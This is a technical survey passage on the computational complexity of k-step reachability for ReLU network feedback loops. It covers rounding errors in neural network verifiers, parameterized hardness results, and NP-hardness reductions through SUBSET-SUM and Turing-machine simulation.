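At t = 1,000,000, the formula for the worked example gives 721,999,998 bits, or about 90 megabytes, for one coefficient. The horizon takes only 20 bits to write in binary, and each additional bit can double the length of the coefficients. Such growth does occur, since the loop x/2 + 1/2 started at 0 has a denominator of 1,000,001 bits after 1,000,000 steps. The NP proof therefore fails for two reasons when k is written in binary: the list of steps can be exponentially long, and so can the numbers.

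*On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) describes the same obstacle in another iterated computation. Value iteration finds the best decisions over H steps by repeatedly taking weighted sums and maxima. It stores only polynomially many values at a time, but a value can halve at every step, which makes it exponentially long when H is written in binary. Long integers can sometimes be avoided by storing only their remainders modulo many small numbers, but nobody knows how to compute a maximum, such as a ReLU, directly and efficiently in that form. The paper proves that the problem is EXPTIME-complete, so polynomial memory does not suffice unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME.

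Rounding every state down to n binary digits, with n in unary, stops the growth, so the rounded problem of Bazille and colleagues is in PSPACE even without a horizon. If all d coordinates lie between 0 and 1, there are about 2^(nd) possible states, each about nd bits long (for n = 24 and d = 2, about 2^48 states of 48 bits). An algorithm can guess the state after the first step and then follow the loop, storing only the current state and a step counter. It can stop after 2^(nd) steps, because by then the trajectory must have repeated a state. Savitch's theorem removes the guessing but squares the memory, which remains polynomial. To prove that the problem is also PSPACE-hard, Bazille and colleagues store the tape of a Turing machine in the digits of two state variables. The machine uses no more tape than its input occupies, so rounding never removes a digit the machine needs.

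### What tools do instead

Most verification tools avoid long numbers by computing in floating point. A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits, 24 in the common 32-bit format and 53 in the 64-bit format, and the computer rounds each result to fit. This keeps operations fast, but the loop can amplify the rounding errors. The 64-bit format cannot store 0.1 exactly and replaces it with an odd multiple of 1/2^55, which is off by about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The tent map doubles this error at every step. The computed trajectory reaches 1 after 55 steps and stays at 0 from the next step on, while the exact trajectory from 0.1 alternates between 0.4 and 0.8 forever. A simulation would wrongly show the loop entering the region x ≥ 0.9.

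Loose bounds also magnify rounding errors in a mixed-integer program. Solvers accept a binary variable δ as 0 if it is within a small tolerance of 0, typically around 10⁻⁶. If the bound u has grown to 2^50, the constraint y ≤ uδ then allows a neuron that should be off to output up to about a billion.

Leading tools return wrong "safe" verdicts under some settings. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a workshop paper from July 2026, Tsao and Talbot ran four verifiers on nine networks from a benchmark with known answers. They disabled the quick searches for counterexamples that normally run first. On two networks that violate their specification, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU both returned "safe". The sample is small, and the experiment doesn't isolate rounding as the cause. α,β-CROWN erred when using its default branch-and-bound search.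 It had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, but its settings for the competition combined a mixed-integer solver with searches for counterexamples.

A tool can guard against rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so that the computed interval contains the exact value. PyRAT does this on CPUs but not on GPUs. In the same experiment, its CPU version made no errors but finished only one of the nine instances within the five-minute limit. JET, a solver that Tsao and Talbot built to round this way on both kinds of processor, also made no errors and finished two instances.

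Rounding even makes it unclear what counts as a counterexample. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the same input sometimes produced different outputs on different hardware, so a violation that a tool had found disappeared when the organizers replayed it. They therefore also reported results with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. But Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that relaxing the constraints can make a safe instance unsafe. Two contradictory answers could then both count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output misses its constraints by at most 10⁻⁴ still earns full points, but it cannot be used to mark another tool's "safe" verdict as wrong.

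Eight of the 13 tools in that competition had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. The counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances correctly, to 955 for Agate. These counts are weak evidence about rounding because the organizers didn't separate the causes, and Agate's developer attributed invalid counterexamples to a programming bug.

A tool that computes exactly can still issue false certificates if the network runs in floating point. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a formally verified tool that computes with exact fractions. It certifies that no image within a given distance of a test image changes the network's answer. For three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far too small to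 matter in practice. He then altered a network that recognizes handwritten digits, adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In the 32-bit format, neighboring numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so most of the detail in each neuron's value is lost before the subtraction. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The tool certified 9,549 test images at the standard distance, and Murray refuted 24 of these certificates. For similarly altered networks on two other image collections, he refuted 204 and 370. Natural training didn't produce such weights in his tests, but a tool that models only exact arithmetic can't detect the rounding errors they cause.

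Another approach is to verify the program code that runs on the device, including its rounding. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) give an example of what this can catch. The function x/(|x| + 1) never decreases in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at the next larger number tested. They ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, while a ReLU loop unrolled over 50 steps has at least 50 layers.

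## Fixing the number of state variables

The reduction from 3-SAT uses a separate state variable for every variable of the formula, but real loops often have only a few. With two inputs, 100 neurons in a single hidden layer have far fewer than 2^100 activation patterns, because each neuron switches between on and off along a line in the plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 cells. An algorithm can visit all of these cells for one step of the loop. Over many steps, the difficulty depends on whether the loop has one state variable or more.

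### Listing the regions of one step

The algorithm in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* takes a network with d inputs and ℓ layers: ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons each and an output layer without ReLUs. It goes through the hidden layers in order and keeps a list of linear regions. For each region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the affine map that the network has computed on it so far. The list starts with a single region, the whole input space.

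Within a stored region, the input of every neuron in the next layer is an affine function of the network's inputs. The points where these functions equal 0 form up to n hyperplanes (lines for d = 2, planes for d = 3). The algorithm lists the cells formed by the hyperplanes, intersects each cell with the region, and uses a linear program to discard intersections that have no interior. For each remaining intersection, it updates the affine map by setting the outputs of neurons with negative inputs to zero.

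For fixed d, n hyperplanes can create on the order of n^d cells. Each hidden layer therefore multiplies the number of regions by at most about n^d, and listing all the regions takes time n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the input length. Deciding one-step reachability then requires solving one more linear program per region, like the one that checks a guessed activation pattern.

The number of regions is polynomial for fixed d and ℓ, but the degree grows quickly with both. One hidden layer of 100 neurons has at most 5,051 regions for two inputs, about 1.3 billion for six and about 1.2 × 10^15 for twelve. A second hidden layer of the same size can roughly square each of these numbers.

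### Why the exponent grows with the number of inputs

Some questions about ReLU networks have much better algorithms than listing all regions. Froese and colleagues studied whether a layer of ReLUs ever gives two different inputs the same output. Different inputs always give different outputs exactly when, in every region, the weight vectors of the "on" neurons span the input space. Their algorithm searches for a region that violates this condition by choosing neurons to switch on, one at a time. By Helly's theorem, it needs to try at most d + 1 candidates at each stage, where d is the number of inputs. Each choice adds a new independent direction, so there are at most d stages. The search therefore has at most (d + 1)^d branches, or 117,649 for six inputs, however many neurons the layer contains. The problem is thus fixed-parameter tractable in d.

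Reachability almost certainly has no such algorithm. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* shows this with a reduction from a clique problem. The problem is to choose one node of each color from a graph with d colors so that an edge joins every two chosen nodes. The reduction gives the network one input per color, so a larger graph with the same number of colors makes the network wider without adding inputs.

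Each node gets a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. Suppose the graph has a red node 1, green nodes 2 and 4, and a blue node 8, with edges 1–2, 1–4, 1–8 and 4–8. The network adds up two kinds of terms:

- For each color, a node term rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 within a distance of 1/8 around the number of each node of that color. It equals 1 when the input for that color is exactly a node's number.
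- For each pair of colors, an edge term does the same within a distance of 1/4 around the sum for each edge between those colors. It depends only on the sum of the two inputs.

The inputs (1, 4, 8) make all three node terms equal to 1, and all three edge terms are also 1 because the pairwise sums 5, 9 and 12 each correspond to an edge of the graph. The total is therefore 6. The inputs (1, 2, 8) give only 5, because no edge joins 2 and 8.

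Even if the inputs lie between the node numbers, the total can't exceed 5 unless the graph contains a clique. No term exceeds 1, so all six terms must be positive for the total to exceed 5. If the node terms are positive, each input is within 1/8 of some node's number, so the sum of two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum for those two nodes. Since different pairs have different sums, the edge term is positive only if an edge joins those two nodes. Each peak takes three ReLUs, so the example needs 24 neurons in one hidden layer. In general, the maximum is d + d(d − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

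This makes the question W[1]-hard in d for one hidden layer. W[1] is the lowest in a sequence of classes W[1], W[2], W[3], …, each contained in the next, and hardness for a higher class is stronger evidence that a problem isn't fixed-parameter tractable. With ℓ layers, the question is W[ℓ−1]-hard. For ℓ ≥ 3, the proof uses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with alternating "and" and "or" can be satisfied by setting exactly d variables to true. Each input encodes one variable, the first hidden layer decodes the inputs, and later layers evaluate the formula from the inside out.

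The reductions also limit the possible running times under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables. If the hypothesis holds, then for any fixed number of layers of two or more, the exponent in the running time must grow at least in proportion to d. Region enumeration is therefore close to optimal, although the constant in the exponent could improve. It is open whether an algorithm could achieve, for example, n^(d/2) for one hidden layer. Like NP-hardness, the lower bound holds even when every neuron has at most two nonzero input weights, because the clique reduction meets that limit.

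### Depth can replace inputs

If the number of layers may grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. The proof encodes many choices in the digits of one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and the question is whether making three of them true can satisfy it. The input 472 then represents making variables 4, 7 and 2 true.

The first hidden layer extracts the leading digit. For each a from 1 to 9, two neurons compute a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between 100a − 1/2 and 100a and stays at 1 after that. For the input 472, four of the nine ramps equal 1 and the rest equal 0, so their sum is 4. Subtracting 400 leaves 72, from which the next layer extracts the 7, and so on. The digits then enter a network that evaluates the formula. An input that isn't a whole number can produce fractional digits, but whatever numbers the evaluating network receives, its output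 is positive only if the formula is satisfiable.

This construction uses one hidden layer per digit. With d inputs, each layer can extract d digits at once, so the number of choices the network can encode grows with the product of depth and input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* uses this to show that, under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can have an exponent that grows more slowly than (ℓ + d)². The product (ℓ − 1)d in the exponent of region enumeration therefore can't be replaced by a sum such as ℓ + d.

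Unrolling a feedback loop over a horizon of k steps chains k copies of the network. The last layer of each copy merges with the first layer of the next because both compute weighted sums, so the unrolled network has k(ℓ − 1) hidden layers. The bound for region enumeration becomes n^(k(ℓ−1)d), which is exponential in k even when d is fixed. With two state variables and one hidden layer of ten neurons, a single step has at most 56 regions, but the bound for ten steps is 56^10, or about 3 × 10^17.

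That bound applies only to enumeration. The hardness results for deep networks don't automatically apply to unrolled loops, because an unrolled loop repeats the same layers and passes only d numbers from one step to the next.

### One state variable

The shortcut used for the tent map, moving an interval forward, works for every continuous F with one state variable because a continuous function maps an interval to an interval. Each step only requires finding the smallest and largest values of F on the current interval.

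If the controller has one hidden layer, the intervals are easy to compute. The graph of F consists of straight segments and bends only where a neuron switches, at x = −b/w for a neuron with weight w and bias b. The smallest and largest values of F on an interval therefore occur at its ends or at bends inside it. With n neurons, each step needs at most n + 2 evaluations, so k steps need at most k(n + 2), or 5,100 for 100 neurons and 50 steps. The endpoints gain at most a fixed number of bits at each step, so the whole calculation takes polynomial time when k is written in unary. The target is reachable at step t exactly when it overlaps the t-th interval.

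If the tent map T starts from the interval [0, 1/8], the first two steps double the right endpoint, giving [0, 1/4] and then [0, 1/2]. The third step gives [0, 1], since T(1/2) = 1. Because T maps [0, 1] onto itself, every state in [0, 1] is reachable after exactly three steps and after any larger number of steps.

If the plant has several affine pieces, F may be discontinuous, and the reachable set can then split into separate intervals. The method still works because each piece of F adds at most two new endpoints per step, so the number of intervals grows at most linearly in k.

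Controllers with more hidden layers have more bends, up to about n^(ℓ−1). An algorithm can list the bends once and reuse the list at each of the k steps, so its running time is about k · n^(ℓ−1). Enumerating the regions of the unrolled network would instead take about n^(k(ℓ−1)), with the horizon k in the exponent.

This is consistent with the NP-hardness of deep networks with one input, even though a loop with one state variable also unrolls into such a network, because the loop must reduce everything to one number at the end of each step. Two endpoints completely describe that number's possible values. The hard network passes more numbers from layer to layer. After extracting the 4 from 472, it passes on both the 4 and the remainder 72, and later the 4, the 7 and the 2. The possible values of a pair, such as a digit and a remainder, form a curve in the plane, and the separate ranges of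 the two numbers don't determine which remainders occur with which digits.

Without a bound on the horizon, even the one-dimensional case is hard to analyze. In 2016, Bazille and colleagues listed as an open question whether unbounded reachability is decidable for one-dimensional piecewise-affine maps.

### Two state variables

With two state variables, the loop can store a list of choices in one and the result so far in the other. Bazille and colleagues prove the hardness half of their NP-completeness theorem this way, using continuous piecewise-affine maps on the unit square. They start from SUBSET-SUM, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the given whole numbers A₁, …, A_m add up to a goal B. Numbers larger than B can't belong to a solution, so one may remove them beforehand.

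The state is a pair (a, b). The first coordinate stores a counter i, which says which number comes next, and the sum σ of the numbers taken so far:

a = i/2^p + σ/2^q.

Here p is log₂(m + 2) rounded up, and q is p + 1 plus log₂(B + 2) rounded up, which is enough to keep the counter and the sum separate. The second coordinate stores the remaining decisions as digits in base 5. In position i, a 1 means "skip Aᵢ" and a 4 means "take Aᵢ". A final 1 in position m + 1 marks the end.

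The initial region consists of all points with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1/2^(p+1) and 0 ≤ b ≤ 1. The first step sends (a, b) to (1/2^p, b), which sets the counter to 1 and the sum to 0. Each of the next m steps reads one digit of b, acts on it, removes it and raises the counter by one. Once the counter reaches m + 1, the state no longer changes.

Let e = a − i/2^p be the part of a that stores the sum, and let h = 1/2^(p+1) be the largest value e may take. Let δ = 5^i·b − 3, which increases from 0 to 1 as b increases across the band of values whose i-th digit is 3.

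| i-th digit of b | New e | New b | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | e | 0 | dead end |
| 1 | e | b − 1/5^i | skip Aᵢ |
| 2 | e | 3/5^i − b | skip Aᵢ and flip the later digits |
| 3 | the smaller of e + δAᵢ/2^q and h − δ(h − (B + 1)/2^q) | 0 | dead end |
| 4 | the smaller of e + Aᵢ/2^q and (B + 1)/2^q | b − 4/5^i | take Aᵢ |

The rule for digit 4 caps the sum at B + 1, so a sum that is too large can't overflow into the counter. The target is a small rectangle in which the counter is m + 1, the stored sum lies between B − 1/2 and B, and b lies between 1/5^(m+1) and 2/5^(m+1).

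As an example, take A = (1, 2) and B = 2. Then p = 2 and q = 5, so a = i/4 + σ/32. The solution skips the 1 and takes the 2, which gives the digits 1, 4 and a final 1, or b = 1/5 + 4/25 + 1/125 = 0.368. The trajectory is

(0, 0.368) → (0.25, 0.368) → (0.5, 0.168) → (0.8125, 0.008).

The first step sets the counter. The second reads the 1, moves the counter from 1 to 2 and subtracts 1/5 from b. The third reads the 4, adds 1/4 to a for the counter and 2/32 for the number 2, and subtracts 4/25 from b. The trajectory ends on the boundary of the target, which is the closed rectangle with a between 0.796875 and 0.8125 and b between 0.008 and 0.016. Taking only the 1 would give a = 0.78125, and taking both numbers would give a = 0.84375, both outside the target.

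The example has two numbers and takes three steps. In general the horizon must be m + 1, because the first step only sets the counter. (Bazille and colleagues set it to m in their theorem, although one of their own lemmas shows that m + 1 steps are necessary. The correction doesn't affect the result.)

### Starting points that encode nothing

The initial region contains every b from 0 to 1, and almost all of these have digits other than 1 and 4, whereas a reduction that starts from a single point can choose one with valid digits. If a point with invalid digits reached the target when no solution existed, the reduction would give the wrong answer. A ReLU network computes only continuous functions, so the map can't simply hold these points fixed, because it would then jump where they border the valid points. Instead, the rules for the digits 0, 2 and 3 connect the rules for 1 and 4 continuously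 without creating false solutions.

At the border between digits 0 and 1, the rule for digit 1 gives b = 0, so the rule for digit 0 can set b to 0 everywhere. Once b is 0, every later digit is 0 and b stays 0. The target requires b to be at least 1/5^(m+1), so such a trajectory never reaches it.

The transition between 1 and 4 is harder to handle because the amount added has to rise from 0 to Aᵢ, so somewhere in between the loop must add a fraction of Aᵢ. Fractions could add up to B even when no subset does, so the rule for digit 3 makes this change while b is 0. In the example, starting with b = 0.7 gives δ = 1/2 at the second step, so the loop adds half of A₁. But b is now 0, and the trajectory reaches (0.765625, 0) and stays there.

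That leaves digit 2. At its lower border the new b must be 1/5^i, to agree with the rule for digit 1, and at its upper border it must be 0. A straight line between these values reverses the order of the points. The effect on the later digits is to replace each digit x by 4 − x, which swaps 0 with 4 and 1 with 3 and leaves 2 unchanged. This can turn meaningless digits into meaningful ones. For example, b = 0.432 has the digits 2, 0, 4 and encodes nothing, yet its trajectory is

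(0, 0.432) → (0.25, 0.432) → (0.5, 0.168) → (0.8125, 0.008),

which reaches the target. This does no harm, because the loop skipped the 1 and took the 2, and that is a genuine solution.

The same holds for every trajectory that reaches the target. It can't use the rule for 0 or 3, so at each step it adds either nothing or exactly Aᵢ. Its sum starts at exactly 0 because the first step resets it. The sum never hits the cap of B + 1, because it would then stay there and miss the target. The final sum is therefore a whole number between B − 1/2 and B, so it equals B, and the numbers added form a solution.

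### From pieces to neurons

The construction defines the map only on strips of the square, one for each value of the counter. Trajectories from the initial region never leave the strips, so the map can take any values elsewhere that keep it continuous. We can cut the rest of the square into triangles whose corners include all the corners of the pieces on the strips, pick values at any new corners, and extend them linearly across each triangle. Each counter value from 1 to m has seven pieces, because the rules for 3 and 4 each have two cases. The strips therefore have 7m + 2 pieces in total, and the gaps add only polynomially many triangles. Clamping the state to the unit square before each step extends the map to the whole plane.

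The remaining step is to turn this list of pieces into a ReLU network that is not exponentially large. *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for this in any dimension, provided the pieces are convex. The algorithm writes the function as a maximum of minima of the affine functions on the pieces and builds the maxima and minima from ReLUs. The number of neurons is at most quadratic in the number of pieces. For 32 pieces, the bound is 3,379 neurons in ten hidden layers for each output.

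Fewer layers are enough in the plane. Zanotti (2025) proves in *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* that every continuous piecewise-affine function with r pieces has a ReLU network with two hidden layers and a number of neurons proportional to r. With one variable, such a function is a sum of r − 1 terms, each plus or minus the maximum of two affine functions, so one hidden layer is enough. With two variables, some functions need maxima of three affine functions, and Zanotti shows that 9r terms, each plus or minus such a maximum, are always enough. The first hidden layer computes the maximum of two of the three functions in each term, and the second computes the maximum of that result and the third function.

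Therefore, k-step reachability is NP-complete for ReLU loops with two state variables and k in unary. Adding idle variables extends the NP-hardness to any larger number of state variables. The problem can be solved in polynomial time for one state variable and a shallow controller, but not for two state variables unless P = NP. Assuming P ≠ NP, reachability is thus not in XP when parameterized by the number of state variables d.

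Unlike the reduction from 3-SAT, the reduction from SUBSET-SUM needs a horizon k that grows with the input. With two state variables and two hidden layers, region enumeration takes time n^(4k) times a polynomial, which is polynomial for every fixed k, so the problem becomes NP-hard only when k can grow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that SUBSET-SUM takes time exponential in m. Since the reduction sets k = m + 1, the hypothesis also rules out any algorithm for two-variable loops that runs in time 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial in the input length, where o(k) is any quantity that grows more slowly than k. The network also grows with m, because its weights include the numbers A₁, …, A_m, so the reduction doesn't show how hard the problem is when the network is fixed and only the horizon grows.

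### Lattice controllers

Choosing a controller with fewer regions per neuron can keep the computation per step low. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) considers ReLU networks that compute N affine functions of the state, take the minimum within each of M groups of these functions, and output the maximum of those minima. Every continuous piecewise-affine controller has this form for some N and M. The plant is affine, with the same A and B at every step.

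The output always equals one of the N affine functions, and it can switch between two of them only where they are equal. For a single control input, these switches occur on at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, regardless of how many layers compute the minima and maxima. The hyperplanes divide the state space into at most about N^(2d) cells, so the exponent is 2d instead of (ℓ − 1)d. With N = 16 and two state variables, there are at most 120 lines and 7,261 cells.

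On each cell the closed-loop map is affine, so it sends the part of the initial region in that cell to a polytope. The exact set of states reachable after one step is the union of these polytopes. Ferlez and Shoukry prove that, for a fixed state dimension d, an algorithm can compute this union in time polynomial in the number of neurons N. The degree of the polynomial grows quickly with d. Computing the inequalities for each polytope contributes a factor of N^(2^(d+1)), whose exponent is 8 for two state variables and 128 for six. Computing only the smallest box around the reachable set avoids this factor, because 2d linear programs per cell then suffice. The remaining power of N is 2d + 3, or 15 for six state variables.

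Another method covers the initial region with small cubes instead of using the cells. It evaluates the controller at the center of each cube and bounds the error using the controller's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. For an initial region of width 1, a desired error of 0.1, and a controller and input matrix that together magnify differences by at most 10, this takes 200^d cubes for d state variables, or 40,000 for two variables and 6.4 × 10^13 for six. For a lattice controller, the largest Lipschitz constant among its N affine functions is a valid upper bound on the controller's own constant. For general ReLU networks with ℓ layers, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*.

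The bound "polynomial in the number of neurons" also applies only if the controller is already a lattice network. Converting another kind of network to a lattice network can make it much larger. Twenty unrolled steps of the tent map take 40 neurons, but a lattice network for the same function needs N = 1,048,576, because the function has that many pieces and each has a different affine function.

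The theorem covers one step, and repeating it doesn't give a polynomial bound for k steps. The second step starts from up to about N^(2d) polytopes, each of which can split into as many again, so the bound after k steps is about N^(2dk), which is exponential in k. The map in the SUBSET-SUM reduction is a maximum of minima of polynomially many affine functions, so k-step reachability with lattice controllers is NP-hard with two or more state variables, and no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time unless P = NP.

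Ferlez and Shoukry's tool L-TLLBox therefore replaces the reachable set with a box around it after every step. Each step starts from a single box, but the box also contains states that the loop can't reach, and later steps include these states in their calculations. Splitting the initial region into smaller parts and following each part separately can reduce this excess. With one state variable there is no excess, because the reachable set is an interval, which is already a box.

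## Fixing the network and letting only the horizon grow

Checking every activation pattern shows that k-step reachability is fixed-parameter tractable in the product ks, but the bound on running time is very large even for a small loop. With s = 20 neurons and k = 10 steps, there are up to 2^200 patterns, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer checking a billion patterns per second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to check that many, and an eleventh step would multiply that time by about a million.

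A running time such as 2^s · k would be far better. For the same loop it comes to about ten million, and each further step adds about a million. The hardness proofs for 3-SAT and SUBSET-SUM don't rule it out, because both use a network that grows with the instance. Ruling it out requires a single network, with fixed weights, that becomes hard to analyze as the number of steps grows. Such a network exists if a ReLU loop can run an arbitrary computer program at a reasonable speed.

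### Storing a tape in a number

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. The rules use the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head to determine what to write, which way to move and which state comes next. Since each move changes the tape only at the head, one can split the tape there into two stacks, with the cells nearest the head on top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts a symbol on the other.

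Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, store each stack of bits in a single number q between 0 and 1. They write q in base 4, with the digit 1 for the bit 0, the digit 3 for the bit 1, and the top of the stack first. A stack holding 0 and below it 1 becomes q = 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, and an empty stack is q = 0. Let clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which replaces values below 0 by 0 and values above 1 by 1. The stack operations are then:

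| Operation | Formula | Result for q = 7/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit b | clip(4q − 2) | 0 |
| Remove the top bit b | 4q − 1 − 2b | 3/4, a stack holding only 1 |
| Put a bit b on top | q/4 + 1/4 + b/2 | 55/64 for b = 1 |
| Test for an empty stack | clip(4q) | 1, meaning "not empty" |

Base 4 is useful because it leaves gaps. Numbers whose first digit is 1 lie between 1/4 and 1/2, and those whose first digit is 3 lie between 3/4 and 1, so the formula for the top bit can rise from 0 to 1 between 1/2 and 3/4. In ordinary binary, the top bit jumps from 0 to 1 at q = 1/2, which no continuous function can do.

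The network stores the machine's internal state in variables that are 0 or 1, and uses them to select which stack operation takes effect. This amounts to multiplying each operation's result q by a variable r that is 1 for the chosen operation and 0 for the others. ReLU networks can't multiply two variables in general, but here rq = clip(q + r − 1), which equals q if r = 1 and 0 if r = 0. The computer scientist Jordan Pollack had conjectured that networks need true multiplication to run arbitrary programs, but this identity makes it unnecessary.

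The 1992 network takes four steps for each move of the machine. With 1,058 units, each computing one clip, it can simulate a universal machine, which can run any other machine from a description of it. In the 1995 journal version, Siegelmann and Sontag needed only one step per move and 886 units, or at most 1,772 ReLUs. According to Siegelmann's *Foundations of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1993), the weights in one version of the simulation can all be fractions with numerators from −4 to 8 and denominators up to 4.

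### Why counters are too slow

Schilling and Zimmermann's two-counter machine also turns a ReLU loop into a general-purpose computer, and their construction is easier to follow. Each step of the loop executes one instruction, which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1 from it, or jumps to another instruction if the counter is 0. Both counters start at 0, so after k steps neither can exceed k, and each holds only about log₂ k bits, or about 10 bits after 1,000 steps.

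A tape of 50 bits, read as a binary number, can be as large as 2^50, or about 10^15. Adding a bit at the end doubles the number, and doubling n takes about n increments. Storing several such numbers in two counters requires even larger values, because the standard method makes them the exponents in a product such as 2^a · 3^b · 5^c. This doesn't matter for undecidability, where the loop may run for any number of steps. With a bounded horizon in unary, however, the reduction would have to write exponentially many marks. Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing computability with neural nets*, also stored tapes in unary and incurred an exponential slowdown, which the base-4 encoding removed.

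### Guessing through a free coordinate

A Turing machine that checks a certificate for an NP problem must get the certificate from somewhere. Siegelmann and Sontag's nondeterministic networks receive a guessed bit from outside at every step. A feedback loop has no such input, so the starting state must contain all the guesses. This is possible if the loop has an extra state variable g that may start anywhere in [0,1] and that the loop reads like a stack:

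b = clip(4g − 2), g′ = 4g − 1 − 2b.

Here b is the guessed bit and g′ is the next value of g. For g = 13/16, 4g − 2 is 5/4, so b = 1 and g′ = 13/4 − 1 − 2 = 1/4. At the next step 4g − 2 is −1, so b = 0 and g′ = 0. The starting value 13/16 therefore gives the bits 1 and 0, which correspond to its base-4 digits 3 and 1.

Most values of g don't encode bits at all. At g = 5/8, for example, b is 1/2, and a machine that receives half a bit can end up in a state that no real computation produces. The loop therefore keeps an error coordinate e, which starts at 0 and at each reading grows by

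min(b, 1 − b) + ReLU(−g′).

The first term is positive when b is strictly between 0 and 1. The second is positive when the leading digit is 0, that is, when g is below 1/4. Neither term is ever negative, so an error can't disappear later. The target requires e = 0, which excludes every trajectory that has used an invalid digit. For g ≤ 1, the two terms together need only four ReLUs:

ReLU(4g − 2) − 2ReLU(4g − 5/2) + ReLU(4g − 3) + ReLU(1 − 4g).

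(For free guesses, the second term is stricter than necessary. Once g falls below 1/4, all later bits are 0, which is a legitimate guess. The term does ensure that g stays in [0,1] on every trajectory that counts.)

After two readings, the starting values with zero error form the four intervals [5/16, 6/16], [7/16, 8/16], [13/16, 14/16] and [15/16, 1], one for each pair of bits. The value g = 13/16 then has no digits left, so a third reading would raise its error to 1. To avoid this, the loop can stop reading once it has enough bits, or g can have more digits. For instance, 5/6 has the digits 3, 1, 1, 1, … and supplies the bits 1, 0, 0, 0, ….

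After m readings there are 2^m intervals, each of length 1/4^m, which together cover 1/2^m of [0,1]. After 50 readings, a random starting value is therefore valid with probability about 10^−15, so simulating the loop from random starting states would almost never produce a valid guess, let alone a correct one.

*Iterated Narrow Networks*, by Bournez and colleagues, shows that a network cannot turn each invalid g into a valid one, because any continuous map from [0,1] into the set of numbers with only the digits 1 and 3 is constant. A continuous function maps an interval to a connected set, and this set has a gap between any two of its members. The paper's network also detects invalid digits, using the same error function as above. It stores the largest error so far rather than the sum, which keeps the error coordinate between 0 and 1.

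### One loop for every formula

These parts combine into a hardness proof for a single network. Take a Turing machine that reads a 3-SAT formula from its tape, guesses a truth value for each variable and accepts if every clause is true. Let F be the ReLU loop that simulates this machine, with the additional coordinates g and e. For a given formula, the instance of k-step reachability is as follows:

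- In the initial region, one tape coordinate equals the number that encodes the formula, e is 0, the machine is in its starting state, and g ranges over [0,1].
- The target requires that the machine has accepted and that e = 0.
- The horizon k is the number of steps the loop needs to simulate the machine on a formula of this length. It is polynomial in that length.

If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives the digits of a g that leads to the target. Conversely, a trajectory that reaches the target uses only genuine bits, so it simulates a run of the machine, and the bits it guessed satisfy the formula.

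The map F, including its weights, neuron count s and state dimension d, is the same for every formula, and so is the target. Only the horizon and the length of one number in the initial region grow with the formula. With k in unary, k-step reachability is therefore NP-complete for this one fixed loop. Unless P = NP, no algorithm runs in time polynomial in the horizon and the length of the regions for each fixed network. This rules out a running time of 2^s · k, and also membership in XP for the parameter s, even if s is combined with d and the bit-size of the weights.

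The proof also gives a rough lower bound on how the time grows with k. For a formula with n variables and a number of clauses proportional to n, a straightforward machine looks up each clause's variables by scanning the list of guesses, which takes about n² moves in total, up to logarithmic factors. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that deciding whether such formulas are satisfiable takes time exponential in n. The time for the fixed loop must therefore grow roughly like 2^√k or faster, while enumerating regions takes c^k for some constant c that depends on the loop.

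The reduction must encode the formula in the initial region. If that region were also fixed, each value of k would give only one instance, and by a classical theorem, no such problem is NP-hard unless P = NP.

Published results come very close to this statement. Bournez and colleagues prove NP-completeness for loops with four state variables and at most four neurons per layer, but their theorem treats the network as part of the input. They also note that a single network can run any Turing machine by simulating a universal one, and they prove that the underlying Turing machine questions stay equally hard for one fixed universal machine. Together, these results give NP-hardness for a fixed loop with d = 4.

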